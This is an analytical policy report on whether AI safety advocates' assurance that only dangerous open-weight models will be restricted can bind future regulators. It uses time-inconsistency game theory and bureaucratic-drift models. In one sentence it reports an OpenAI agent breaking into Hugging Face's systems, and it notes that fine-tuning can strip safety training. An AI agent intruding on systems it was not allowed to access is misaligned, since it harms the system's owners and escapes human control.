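# Why Today's AI Safety Advocates Cannot Bind Future Regulators on Open-Weight Models

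## What has been promised about open-weight models, and by whom?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) in *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026). Anyone with those weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking Moonshot. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send in questions and get back answers. A developer can release the weights and still withhold the training code and data, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*.

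Some AI safety advocates, meaning people who want protection against catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it, assure supporters of open models that the rules should restrict only models with dangerous capabilities and leave developers free to publish the rest. This report calls that assurance "the promise". Supporters of open models fear that the threshold will be lowered until it covers ordinary models. Safety advocates tend to fear the opposite, that the threshold will stay fixed while the technology advances past it. Both fears concern people who may not have taken office yet, because the advocates making the promise will not run the agencies, legislatures or emergency responses that later decide what counts as "dangerous".

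### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that serves a closed model can close an account, add a filter or take the model offline. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can do none of this to the copies on other people's machines. Both sides of the debate accept this. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) starts from this loss of control. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter defending open weights, the companies concede that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse". Safety training can also be undone. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that if a developer teaches a model not to hack, anyone who downloads it can teach it to hack again.

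Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the authorities should have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed". A regulator can block the release of an open-weight model but cannot reverse it. If the agency mistakenly approves a closed model, it can order the company to restrict it the following month, but it has no such remedy once a model's weights are public. The standard that the agency applies on the day of release therefore matters a great deal.

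### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The threshold is the level above which a model's developer faces extra duties or may not release the model openly. Lawmakers can set it in two main ways.

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer can calculate the figure before testing the model, and two people who calculate it honestly should get about the same answer. But the figure is only a proxy for danger. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes the problem worse because it produces a strong model with much less computation than training from scratch.

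A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon. This is much closer to what people worry about. But somebody has to choose the tests, decide how much help counts as real, and say how hard testers must try to draw out the ability, and honest people can easily disagree about all of these choices.

Compute and capability thresholds also fail differently over time. A compute threshold becomes outdated unless someone amends it, and supporters of open models can fight the amendment because it is public. A capability threshold can keep the same wording for years while its meaning shifts, because the people who run the tests can interpret "real help" more strictly or more loosely. The fear that a threshold will stay fixed for too long therefore applies most to compute thresholds, but the fear that it will gradually shift applies at least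 as much to capability thresholds.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

The best-known recent version of the promise came out of a dispute over Kimi K3. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Four days after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US administration were reviving plans for de facto bans on such models. Officials wary of stifling innovation had blocked similar plans the year before, but some of them had since left. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government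 to eliminate their open-source competition.

The industry letter followed on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little late, OpenAI. They argue that open weights spread access to AI, maintain competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let many outsiders find and fix flaws. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This request is more modest than it sounds because it leaves room for later restrictions. A restriction that is premature in 2026 may be timely in 2028, and harms that have not yet been demonstrated may be demonstrated by then.

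Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it came out, Amodei published a statement on the Anthropic website, writing near the top, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

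The rest of the statement discusses two dangers. Amodei's primary concern is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, builds stronger models than the United States has and uses them for military superiority or repression at home. This danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights, and the worst of them might be one that the Chinese army keeps to itself. The secondary concern is that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves misbehave. Open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones here, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can monitor use. Amodei argues that banning Chinese open models in American businesses would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

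Amodei instead asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He wants the question of whether open models carry extra risk to be settled by the tests, not beforehand. He agrees with much of what the industry letter says about access, competition and customer control, but doubts that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he argues, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while the defence takes years.

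The promise depends on the words "sufficiently capable", which the statement does not define. Anthropic (2026) was more exact a month earlier, in a policy framework addressed mainly to the US federal government. Its duties would fall on developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the revenue and spending test exempts small firms. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei pointed to exemptions of this sort when answering critics in August.

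So the public assurance is about capability, while the draft rule is about compute and money. Anthropic offers compute and money as a rough guide to capability, and says that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The draft rule would exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model but require testing from a rich developer with a harmless model above the 10^25 compute threshold. Anthropic also wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, but does not say that the review may only raise the thresholds.

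### The objection in Techdirt

Two days after the statement, Masnick (2026) replied bluntly in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, on the technology-policy blog Techdirt. Masnick paraphrased Amodei as saying that nobody should ban open-weight models, but that the US should ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible".

The argument is strongest on distillation. Masnick reasons in Techdirt that if testing before release is the right tool, it will catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hinders cheaper competitors. Masnick is less critical of the other two measures, because chip controls at least don't target a business model and the testing would apply to Claude as well. Even so, legally required testing can turn into costly box-checking that only the largest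 companies can afford.

Masnick's objection is right about the effect on open models but only partly right about safety. Amodei says that distillation lets China build much better models than its chip supply would otherwise allow, and that chip controls have the side benefit of hampering models beyond the reach of American law. Since the best open models are mostly Chinese, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both make the best open models worse. But the claim that a distillation crackdown adds nothing to safety holds only for the danger of misuse. Amodei defends the crackdown mainly as a way to slow an authoritarian state, and pre-release testing does nothing about a model that a foreign army never releases. Masnick has not answered that argument, though a reader may still reject the aim or think the drawbacks too great.

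Anthropic itself has shared Masnick's concern about testing. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), the company warned that tests which measure safety accurately but are hard to administer could produce a system that "favors companies with greater resources". It also explained why the same test can burden open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer who discovers a serious misuse can add a filter, or check who is asking before letting anyone adjust the model. A developer who wants to publish weights must make the model itself resistant to misuse, even after other people retrain it. Anthropic acknowledged that guarantees of this kind are very costly. In 2026 Amodei pointed to new training methods that may help, but he did not say that they work.

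Alexander raises a bigger problem for me-too readings of the statement than anything in Techdirt. Alexander writes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, and that Amodei does not address what should happen then. If that expectation is right, the best open models will soon lose their protection without anyone changing the threshold. Supporters of open models would then lose what they thought they had, even if the advocates kept their word.

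### Position, forecast and commitment

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "promise", which can refer to a position, a forecast or a commitment. A position is what the speaker favours, and it is honest if the speaker holds it. A forecast is what the speaker expects regulators to do, and it is good if events bear it out. A commitment is an undertaking that somebody cannot break, or cannot break without a penalty, so judging one means asking who is bound and what happens to them if they break it.

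In an essay from August 2026, Alexander is neutral on open weights, would not spend political capital on a ban, and reports that most AI safety organisations have also "remained quietly neutral". Explicit promises are therefore rarer among these organisations than their critics might suppose. Yet Alexander also predicts that after the first anthrax mailing in which AI helps someone kill two people, "the government will go into panic mode and ban everything". Such a ban would not show that Alexander had been insincere, but it would ruin a company that had heard only the neutral position and built its business on open models.

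Amodei's statement that "We have not and are not advocating for a ban" is a position carefully limited to the past and present. In the June essay, Amodei had already written that more aggressive measures may become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his August restatement that the right rules can "leave room for open-weights models", but whoever writes the rules will decide whether they do. Anthropic took a similar position in March 2024. It said that the "vast majority" of AI systems, perhaps all of them, were safe to publish and would remain so, but that the norms at the frontier would have to change if more capable models could lead to catastrophic accidents. The company added that it was not impartial and lacked the legitimacy to say what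 should be acceptable in open models. It also said that regulations tend to accumulate and are hard to remove once passed, which is close to what supporters of open models have been saying.

Readers can easily mistake such a position for a forecast. In Forward Future's *The Refusal Nobody Tests For*, the newsletter writer takes Amodei to favour exempting less capable models from testing, and concludes that on those terms the mandate "wouldn't touch most people reading this". In Amodei's statement, the exemption appears in a parenthesis about recent industry proposals that Amodei found heartening. The writer has attributed somebody else's proposal to Amodei, then treated it as a prediction of who will have to comply with a future law. The mistake is understandable, because people who build on open models need to know what will happen to them, and a prominent executive's stated preference is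 the closest thing they have to an answer.

Amodei runs a company and has no vote in Congress or authority over any agency, so the statement cannot by itself be a commitment about the law. Amodei could pledge only Anthropic's own conduct, such as spending money against any bill that pushes the threshold below a stated level, and the statement contains no such pledge. Officials who do hold power can also take a position without making a commitment. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House left open models out of its voluntary testing framework in August, but a later White House can write another framework.

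The closest thing to a commitment in Anthropic's proposals is a list of safeguards in the June framework, which Anthropic presents as options for lawmakers to combine as they choose. An agency might have to go to court before imposing a remedy, act only on listed violations rather than its own view of the risk, or treat equally capable models alike. These safeguards would rightly restrain officials tempted to overreach, but they limit what an agency may do to developers already above the threshold. For the yearly review of the threshold itself, Anthropic asks only in general terms for safeguards against "overbroad discretion". None of these proposals binds anyone until a legislature enacts it.

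## Why might a regulator who means the promise today break it later?

Suppose a legislature enacts the promise and gives the job to a regulator who sincerely wants harmless open-weight models to reach the public. That regulator may still break it, even if they stay in office, nobody lobbies or bribes them, and no new fact about the models comes to light. Economists call the reason time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when announced stops being best for the same decision-maker once others have acted on it. A change of regulator would add a further risk.

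### The flood plain and the patent

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where society would be better off without houses. Houses there would need costly dams and levees, so the government would like people to believe that it will never build them. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once a town stands on the plain, the levees are worth their cost, and the government builds them. People can foresee this, so they build houses there anyway.

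Patents raise the same problem. Before an invention exists, the government wants inventors to expect a temporary monopoly so that the research is worth paying for. Once the invention exists, the public would gain most if everybody could copy it immediately. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously recommend cancelling patents on this ground, because later inventors would see it happen. Patents are the closer match for open-weight models because in both cases the government wants somebody to invest and can later gain by withdrawing the reward.

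Both stories can happen under a good government, because the problem comes from discretion, an official's freedom to choose policy case by case instead of following a rule fixed in advance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to the prize, stresses that the problem does not come from a conflict of aims between government and citizens, or from governments reacting to unforeseen shocks. Stokey's *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) points out that it appears even in a society of identical households. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should follow rules, but not because they are "stupid or evil".

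They show this with two periods. Call the government's policies π₁ and π₂, people's decisions x₁ and x₂, and the welfare of society S. A government with discretion waits until the second period and picks the π₂ that makes S as large as possible, treating x₁ as history. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would also count its effect on x₁, because people make their early decisions with an eye on later policy. Its calculation therefore contains an extra term:

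(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the square bracket measures how much people change their early decisions when they expect a different later policy. The bracket measures how much that change matters to society, both directly and through what people do afterwards. If either part is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting to choose the later policy. Otherwise it will generally do worse by waiting, even though it makes the best available choice at every step.

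*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) models this problem as a trade-off between the temptation to break a promise and the penalty for doing so. The central bank would like to keep inflation at zero, but once people have settled their expectations, surprise inflation would raise employment or shrink the government's debts. People know this and expect inflation from the start, so the bank ends up with the inflation but not the gain. In suitable units, the bank's loss is −1 if it cheats a public that trusts it, 0 if it keeps to a zero-inflation rule, and +1 if it has discretion and everyone knows it. Barro and Gordon added that a policymaker's fear of losing its reputation can partly substitute for a formal rule, which matters when a regulator faces many developers in turn. Their companion paper, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a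 Natural-Rate Model* (1981), describes discretion as the kind of rule that "provides no guarantees about the government's future behavior".

### A developer, a regulator and the next model

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a business on open-weight models. Setting it up costs 60, which covers staff, computing power, tools, and a first round of models that people can use freely. The business returns 100 if the developer may release its next model with open weights. If not, it returns only 20, perhaps from selling access to the model on the developer's own servers.

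The regulator cares about the public. If the developer invests and the regulator allows the release, the public gets 50 in benefit and bears 30 in expected harm, a net gain of 20. If the developer invests and the regulator then restricts the model, the public gets 35. The restriction avoids the harm, and the public keeps most of the benefit because the earlier models are already in use and the engineers already have their skills. If the developer never invests, both sides get nothing.

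| What happens | Developer's gain | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not invest | 0 | 0 |
| The developer invests and the regulator allows release | 100 − 60 = 40 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| The developer invests and the regulator restricts | 20 − 60 = −40 | 35 |

Before anyone has spent anything, the regulator compares 20 with 0 and sincerely promises openness. If it could sign a contract then to allow the release, it would, and both sides would be better off.

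Once the developer has spent the 60, the public already has 35 in benefit. Allowing the release would add another 15 in benefit but 30 in expected harm, so the regulator now gains 15 by restricting it. The regulator has the same values and information as before, but it no longer needs the promise to get the developer to start.

The developer can work this out too, so it expects the regulator to restrict, foresees a loss of 40, and keeps its money. Nobody builds anything, and both sides end with 0 when they could have had 40 and 20. The regulator cannot fix this by insisting that it is sincere, because the developer may well believe that and still doubt that the regulator will prefer openness after the developer has invested.

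If the developer puts the chance of release at p, it expects to get back 20 + 80p, which covers the cost of 60 only when p is at least one half. A modest loss of the regulator's credibility can therefore stop a project altogether if it moves the developer's estimate from just above one half to just below.

Whether the regulator is tempted to break the promise also depends on the expected harm. If the harm is below 15, the regulator has no reason to restrict the model even after the investment, so it keeps the promise without any help. If the harm is above 50, the public would lose from the release even counting everything the developer had built, so the regulator should never have promised to allow it. The problem arises between 15 and 50, where models are worth having on the whole but carry some real risk. Developers need more reassurance about these models than about low-risk ones.

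### How well the example fits open models

Much of the investment is sunk. A developer cannot resell computing time it has already used for training, and a team that has spent two years making models easy for outsiders to run and adapt has skills that are worth less in a closed company. But the size of the loss depends on what the developer can earn without releasing the weights. If it can earn 60 or more by hosting the model itself, it will invest no matter what the regulator does later. A large firm with its own data centres may be able to earn that much, but a small laboratory whose customers want to run the model on their own machines probably cannot, so doubts about the promise should deter small laboratories first.

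Fear of blame also tempts the regulator to restrict open models. If someone uses one in an attack, the public can see the victims and ask who approved the release, but the products that a restriction prevented get no such attention. An official who gives extra weight to visible harm will feel a stronger temptation than the 15 in the example, especially after a scare. Scott Alexander forecast an extreme version of this, in which the government would "ban everything" after an AI-assisted anthrax mailing.

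The regulator has to decide before a model is released, because release is irreversible. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, accounts for this by including a one-off loss from open release in its baseline. Irreversibility also gives supporters of open models some protection. A government can raise the tax on a factory after its owner has built it, but it cannot take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer is mostly at risk from decisions about its next model.

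The 35 is harder to defend because it assumes that most of the public benefit arrives before the release in question. This is plausible when the developer has already published useful models and the regulator is judging one more, but much less plausible for a developer's first model, since cheap access, outside inspection and competition all begin with publication. If only 15 of the 50 were secure beforehand, the regulator would get 15 by restricting and 20 by allowing release, so it would keep its promise out of self-interest. The temptation to break the promise should therefore grow as an open ecosystem matures, because the public would have more benefits from earlier models even if the next one were never released.

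The example also assumes that a restriction prevents all 30 of the harm. Commey's central point is that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights, copy a hosted model's abilities by distillation, or download a foreign model. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, which under its formula means about 61 per cent of them would have one within a year. If all the harm came from such attackers and was proportional to the share with access after a year, restriction would prevent only about 12 of the 30. The regulator would then get roughly 17 by restricting, less than the 20 from allowing the release, and would no longer be tempted to break the promise.

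Casual attackers, by contrast, have few other ways to get a new capability, so in Commey's model a restriction keeps nearly all of it from them. With the numbers used here, the regulator is tempted to break the promise only if restriction would prevent more than half the harm. Whether the regulator is tempted therefore depends on who would do the damage, which officials would have to determine empirically for each capability.

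Foreign substitutes further weaken the case for intervening. A commentary on the Moonshot affair, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), argues that an American ban on Chinese models would do little about cyberattacks because people elsewhere could still download them. It adds that Hugging Face, a model repository, used a Chinese open model to defend itself against an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. The argument works well for a model already on the internet but less well for an American model with an ability that no published model yet has, which is where a regulator would be most inclined to step in.

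The example also differs from the pure theory in that its regulator ignores the developer's loss, whereas the government in Stokey's society of identical households wants what its citizens want. Restricting gains the public 15 and costs the developer 80, so a regulator who gave the developer's money even a fifth of the weight of the public's would keep the promise. An industry ministry might do that, but an agency whose purpose is to prevent catastrophes may not, and its staff could think it improper to weigh a company's profits against public safety. The choice of which body decides therefore affects how strong the temptation to break the promise will be.

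The developer may also have its own reasons to abandon openness. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) reports that, among released models, those that perform better tend to have more closed components. A developer whose model turns out to be very good may be able to earn more by selling access. In that case release is no longer worth 80 more to it than restriction, and some of the retreat from open weights that people blame on regulators would have happened anyway.

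In the example nothing gets built, but developers are still releasing open-weight models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 while American officials were arguing about bans, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports growing adoption of Chinese open-weight models overseas. This may be because Moonshot does not depend on an American regulator for most of its return, or because developers put the chance of being allowed to release well above one half. The example is better read as showing that some projects, though not all, would go ahead under a believable promise but not under a doubtful one. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott suspected a similar effect, that companies were holding back from new sources of oil because they feared future price controls, but they gave no data. It is similarly hard to show that fear of regulation is now suppressing open models, since projects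 that don't go ahead leave little trace.

### When restriction keeps the promise

If new tests show, after the developer has invested, that the next model would give real help to people planning attacks, the expected harm rises from 30 to 60. Allowing the release would then give the public 50 − 60 = −10, while restriction would still give 35. The regulator restricts the model, which keeps the original promise to restrict dangerous models and leave the rest alone.

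The developer loses 40 in either case, but the two cases affect investment differently. Suppose everyone knows there is a one-in-five chance of such a discovery, and that the regulator will restrict the model only if it happens. The developer then has an 80 per cent chance of release and expects to get back 84 on its 60, so it invests. Developers can accept the risk that a regulator will respond to bad news, as drug companies accept the risk that a medicine will fail its trials, but they won't invest if they expect the regulator to restrict the model whatever the news.

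This distinction was in the theory from the start. Kydland and Prescott say in a footnote that uncertainty is not the central issue, because a plan can specify different actions for different observations. Barro and Gordon likewise work out rules under which the central bank's action varies with the state of the economy. A promise can therefore be conditional, and a regulator breaks it only by departing from what it would have announced at the beginning had it known then what it knows now. Restricting this model is a breach if harm is 30, because the regulator would still have promised to allow its release, but not if harm is 60, because it would never have made that promise.

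The wording of the threshold could let a regulator break the promise while following the law. Suppose the law allows restrictions on any model whose release "would do more harm than good". The model in the example passes this test before the investment, when its release would do 50 in good and 30 in harm. It fails afterwards, because release would then add only 15 in good against the same 30 in harm. The regulator could restrict it, leaving the developer with the loss that the promise was supposed to prevent. Supporters of open models should ask whether benefits the public already enjoys count in the model's favour.

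*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers some reassurance about conditional policies. It studies a firm that scales up a technology which nobody can scale back, while the firm and the regulator learn about its dangers both from using it and from waiting. A cap that moves as evidence comes in gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator will have no reason to abandon later. But the firm in this model pays no entry cost and wants to go too fast, so the regulator never has to persuade it to start. In the developer's case, the need to persuade creates the problem, so the result does not show that a regulator would keep to a moving threshold there.

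### Why an honest regulator may not look honest

In both cases, the public sees the regulator promise openness, the developer spend 60, and the regulator then restrict the model. The cases differ only in whether expected harm was 30 or 60, which the public may have no way to check.

Economists met this problem in central banking. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, considers a central bank with information that the public lacks. People cannot tell whether such a bank is breaking its word or responding to a shock. Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, study a variant of that model in which the bank has a private forecast of the demand for money, and the best policy is to let the money supply grow in line with that forecast. If a law orders the bank to do so, the bank can overstate its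 forecast, print more money than it should, and appear to be obeying the law. People understand this, so they disregard the announcement, and an honest bank fares no better than a dishonest one. Even when the demand for money becomes visible later, nobody can tell whether the bank lied about its forecast or forecast badly.

An AI regulator is in the same position, and in some ways a worse one. A regulator who wants to restrict a model with an expected harm of 30 has a strong incentive to announce 60. The evidence may come from classified intelligence, or from tests that the agency cannot publish without helping the people it fears. Expected harm is also a judgement about events that may never occur. A central bank's critics can at least see the inflation figures, but if an AI agency restricts a model and the attack it feared does not happen, neither side can prove whether it would have happened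 without the restriction.

Regulators may not be sure of their own motives either. An official who counts every possible harm double after a scare will raise a harm estimate from 30 to 60 without any new evidence about the model, and will sincerely believe the higher number.

A rough calculation shows how a regulator can lose developers' trust by keeping its promise. Suppose developers think there is a 70 per cent chance that the regulator is honest and restricts only when harm really has risen to 60, which happens one time in five. They think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is opportunistic and will restrict every time. They therefore put the chance of release at 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, which is just enough for a developer to invest. Harm then rises to 60, and an honest regulator restricts the model as promised. Developers can see the restriction but not the evidence behind it.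 The probability that the regulator is honest and restricts was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that it is opportunistic and restricts was 0.3, so their belief that it is honest falls from 70 per cent to about 32 per cent. The next developer puts the chance of release at about 25 per cent and does not invest.

The regulator in this story did nothing wrong. If the test results had been public and convincing, developers would have had no reason to change their view of it. Barro and Gordon similarly foresaw that a central bank will sometimes lose its reputation through bad luck when people cannot tell its actions apart from events outside its control. Doubts about a sincere government can harm it in other ways too. Backus and Driffill (1984), in *Inflation and Reputation*, use the lack of credibility to explain why an attempt to lower inflation may cause a recession.

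This problem should worry safety advocates as well as supporters of open models. An honest regulator who knows that any restriction will look like a betrayal has a reason to avoid restrictions, including ones it believes are right. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a case in which the wish to look good in the current period destroys all the value of the relationship, contrary to the usual view that concern for reputation improves behaviour. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Reputation in Markets*, describe the general mechanism as "pandering", where reputation rewards the wrong kind of effort. In the example, a regulator who approves a model with an expected harm of 60, just to show that it keeps its promises, gives the public −10 when it could have had 35. Ely and Välimäki also find that such losses are avoidable when all the parties have long-run aims. This gives some reason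 for hope if the same companies and agencies expect to deal with one another for years, though an official who expects to leave soon may not share those aims.

Oh and Garfinkel conclude that a rule can restrain the central bank only if it does not depend on information that only the bank has. Kydland and Prescott prefer simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. A compute threshold comes close to meeting this standard because its arithmetic leaves little room for dispute. But it will not cover a model that was trained with little computation and turns out to carry an expected harm of 60. A capability threshold can cover that model, provided that developers accept test results they may not be allowed to see.

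## Who will decide what counts as dangerous once the advocates have had their say?

In the developer's example, the regulator who made the promise was the same one later tempted to break it. When an AI safety advocate makes the promise in 2026, other people will make the decision, so the problem goes beyond time inconsistency. A successor who restricts a fairly safe model in 2029 may have wanted to do so since 2023, and breaks no promise because they never made one.

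A developer who is sure that an advocate is sincere therefore still knows nothing about the official who will judge its next model. Reputation is also a weaker constraint here. Barro and Gordon thought the fear of losing it could partly replace a formal rule, but a new official has no record of keeping the advocate's promise and may even gain by publicly breaking with the people who made it.

### What each decision-maker can change

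Advocates can draft a threshold and lobby for it. Legislators decide whether to enact it, and they can set the number in the statute or leave it to an agency. The agency writes the detailed rules, chooses the tests and grants exemptions, so its staff will settle most individual cases. A later Congress can amend or repeal the statute.

Presidents have less power over the text of the law than over the people who apply it. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), describes the limits. A president can use the veto to keep a new law close to the existing one, but not to push Congress further than it wants to go. An executive order can set procedures and standards for agencies, but it cannot contradict a statute or create new authority, and Congress can refuse to fund it. Executive orders therefore matter most where Congress is too divided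 to respond.

A president also appoints the heads of agencies and can change an agency's purpose. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported one such change in 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could keep the institute's tests even without "safety" in its name, but officials made the change without a vote in Congress.

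Judges can rule that the agency has misread the statute, or that the statute demands more than its drafters expected. An emergency official may act before any of the others can respond, using powers that legislators wrote for a different crisis. Scott Alexander's forecast of a panicked ban is about such officials.

### Why Congress may be unable to put the threshold back

Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency moves away from what the lawmakers who created its powers intended. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) shows why Congress may fail to correct drift even when lawmakers notice it immediately and have not changed their minds.

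Suppose the House of Representatives wants a compute threshold of 10^25.2 operations, the Senate wants 10^25.8 and the president wants 10^26.4. They compromise on a law that sets the threshold at 10^26 and lets an agency revise it after a yearly review. Each prefers a threshold closer to its own first choice, measured by the exponent. A new law can overturn the agency's decision only if all three agree.

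The agency now lowers the threshold to 10^25.2, exactly what the House wanted. The Senate and the president would both prefer to return to 10^26, but the House will not pass the bill, so the agency's decision stands. The new threshold is about a sixth of the figure in the law, and a developer who trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, well below the original threshold, now needs permission to publish it.

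| The agency moves the threshold to | What the House, Senate and president can agree to do |
|---|---|
| 10^25.0 | Raise it to somewhere between 10^25.2 and 10^25.4 |
| 10^25.2 | Nothing, because the House would block any increase |
| 10^26.4 | Nothing, because the president would veto any cut |
| 10^26.6 | Cut it to somewhere between 10^26.2 and 10^26.4 |

If the agency sets the threshold anywhere from 10^25.2 to 10^26.4, a roughly sixteenfold range, at least one of the three will block any change. Even if the agency goes below that range, to 10^25.0, the original 10^26 will not return, because the House would accept a small increase but prefers 10^25.0 to 10^26. Safety advocates have as much to worry about as supporters of open models, since the agency can raise the threshold to 10^26.4 as safely as it can lower it to 10^25.2.

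Whether the agency raises or lowers the threshold depends on whom it answers to. McCubbins and colleagues note that presidents have an advantage over Congress because they can dismiss agency heads and issue orders without anyone's agreement. In the example, an agency head who wanted to stay in the job would raise the threshold towards 10^26.4. An agency that the president cannot easily control would be more likely to cut it to 10^25.2.

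The example leaves out some of the ways Congress can respond. It can override a veto with two-thirds of both chambers, which would make the agency's position at 10^26.4 less secure but would not affect 10^25.2, where the House itself objects. Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills. McCubbins and colleagues point out that these bills cover so many programmes that members may agree to stop every agency from drifting, even though each member would have welcomed some of the drift. The agency is therefore safest when lawmakers treat the threshold as a separate issue.

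The three scholars use air pollution policy as evidence. After Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, courts read them as requiring the government to prevent "significant deterioration" of air quality, a reading that McCubbins and colleagues argue lawmakers had not anticipated. They conclude that Congress could not restore its original policy because the House, Senate and president were too divided to amend the courts' version substantially. In 1977 Congress did change the procedures of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), requiring a fuller written record and clearer reasons for its decisions. This is one case, and the scholars chose it to illustrate their theory, but it shows that a court, like an agency, can change a policy in a way that Congress cannot reverse.

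### Procedures that slow an agency down

If Congress cannot reliably correct drift afterwards, it has to prevent it. The simplest method is to specify in the law exactly what the agency must do. This works badly where knowledge changes quickly, as it does with AI, so lawmakers also control how the agency reaches its decisions. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* summarises the three scholars' 1987 article, which proposes that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy without having to watch every agency themselves.

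Under the most formal procedure, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with witnesses, and publish its evidence and reasons. The long delay is partly intentional, because it lets companies and campaigners warn their allies in Congress before the new policy takes effect and gains defenders. A developer of open-weight models would have months of notice before the agency lowered a compute threshold. But the same delay would hold up a justified increase in an outdated threshold, and somebody could publish a model's weights while officials were still taking comments on a newly discovered danger.

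Lawmakers can also influence the decision by choosing who bears the burden of proof. McCubbins and colleagues contrast medicines, which a company must prove safe before selling them, with chemicals, which the government had to prove dangerous before it could keep them off the market. The choice matters for open models because the evidence about rare catastrophes will often be inconclusive. After an inconclusive test, a developer could publish the model if the agency must prove danger, but not if the developer must prove safety. A later amendment could therefore make a law much stricter without changing its threshold, by shifting the burden of proof to developers.

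Procedures do not always favour the groups lawmakers meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla, 1998) examines how the agency that ran Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, handled comments on a new system for paying doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit. Balla cautions that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways.

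Even procedures that work as intended do not keep a policy fixed. McCubbins and colleagues expect an agency to follow the groups its procedures favor, so its policy changes when those groups change their minds. Suppose Congress gives large AI companies a formal role because they support open weights, as many of them did in the industry letter of July 2026. If those companies later make most of their money from closed models, their advice may change, leaving the small developers Congress meant to protect without their support.

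### Protection against one kind of drift can worsen the other

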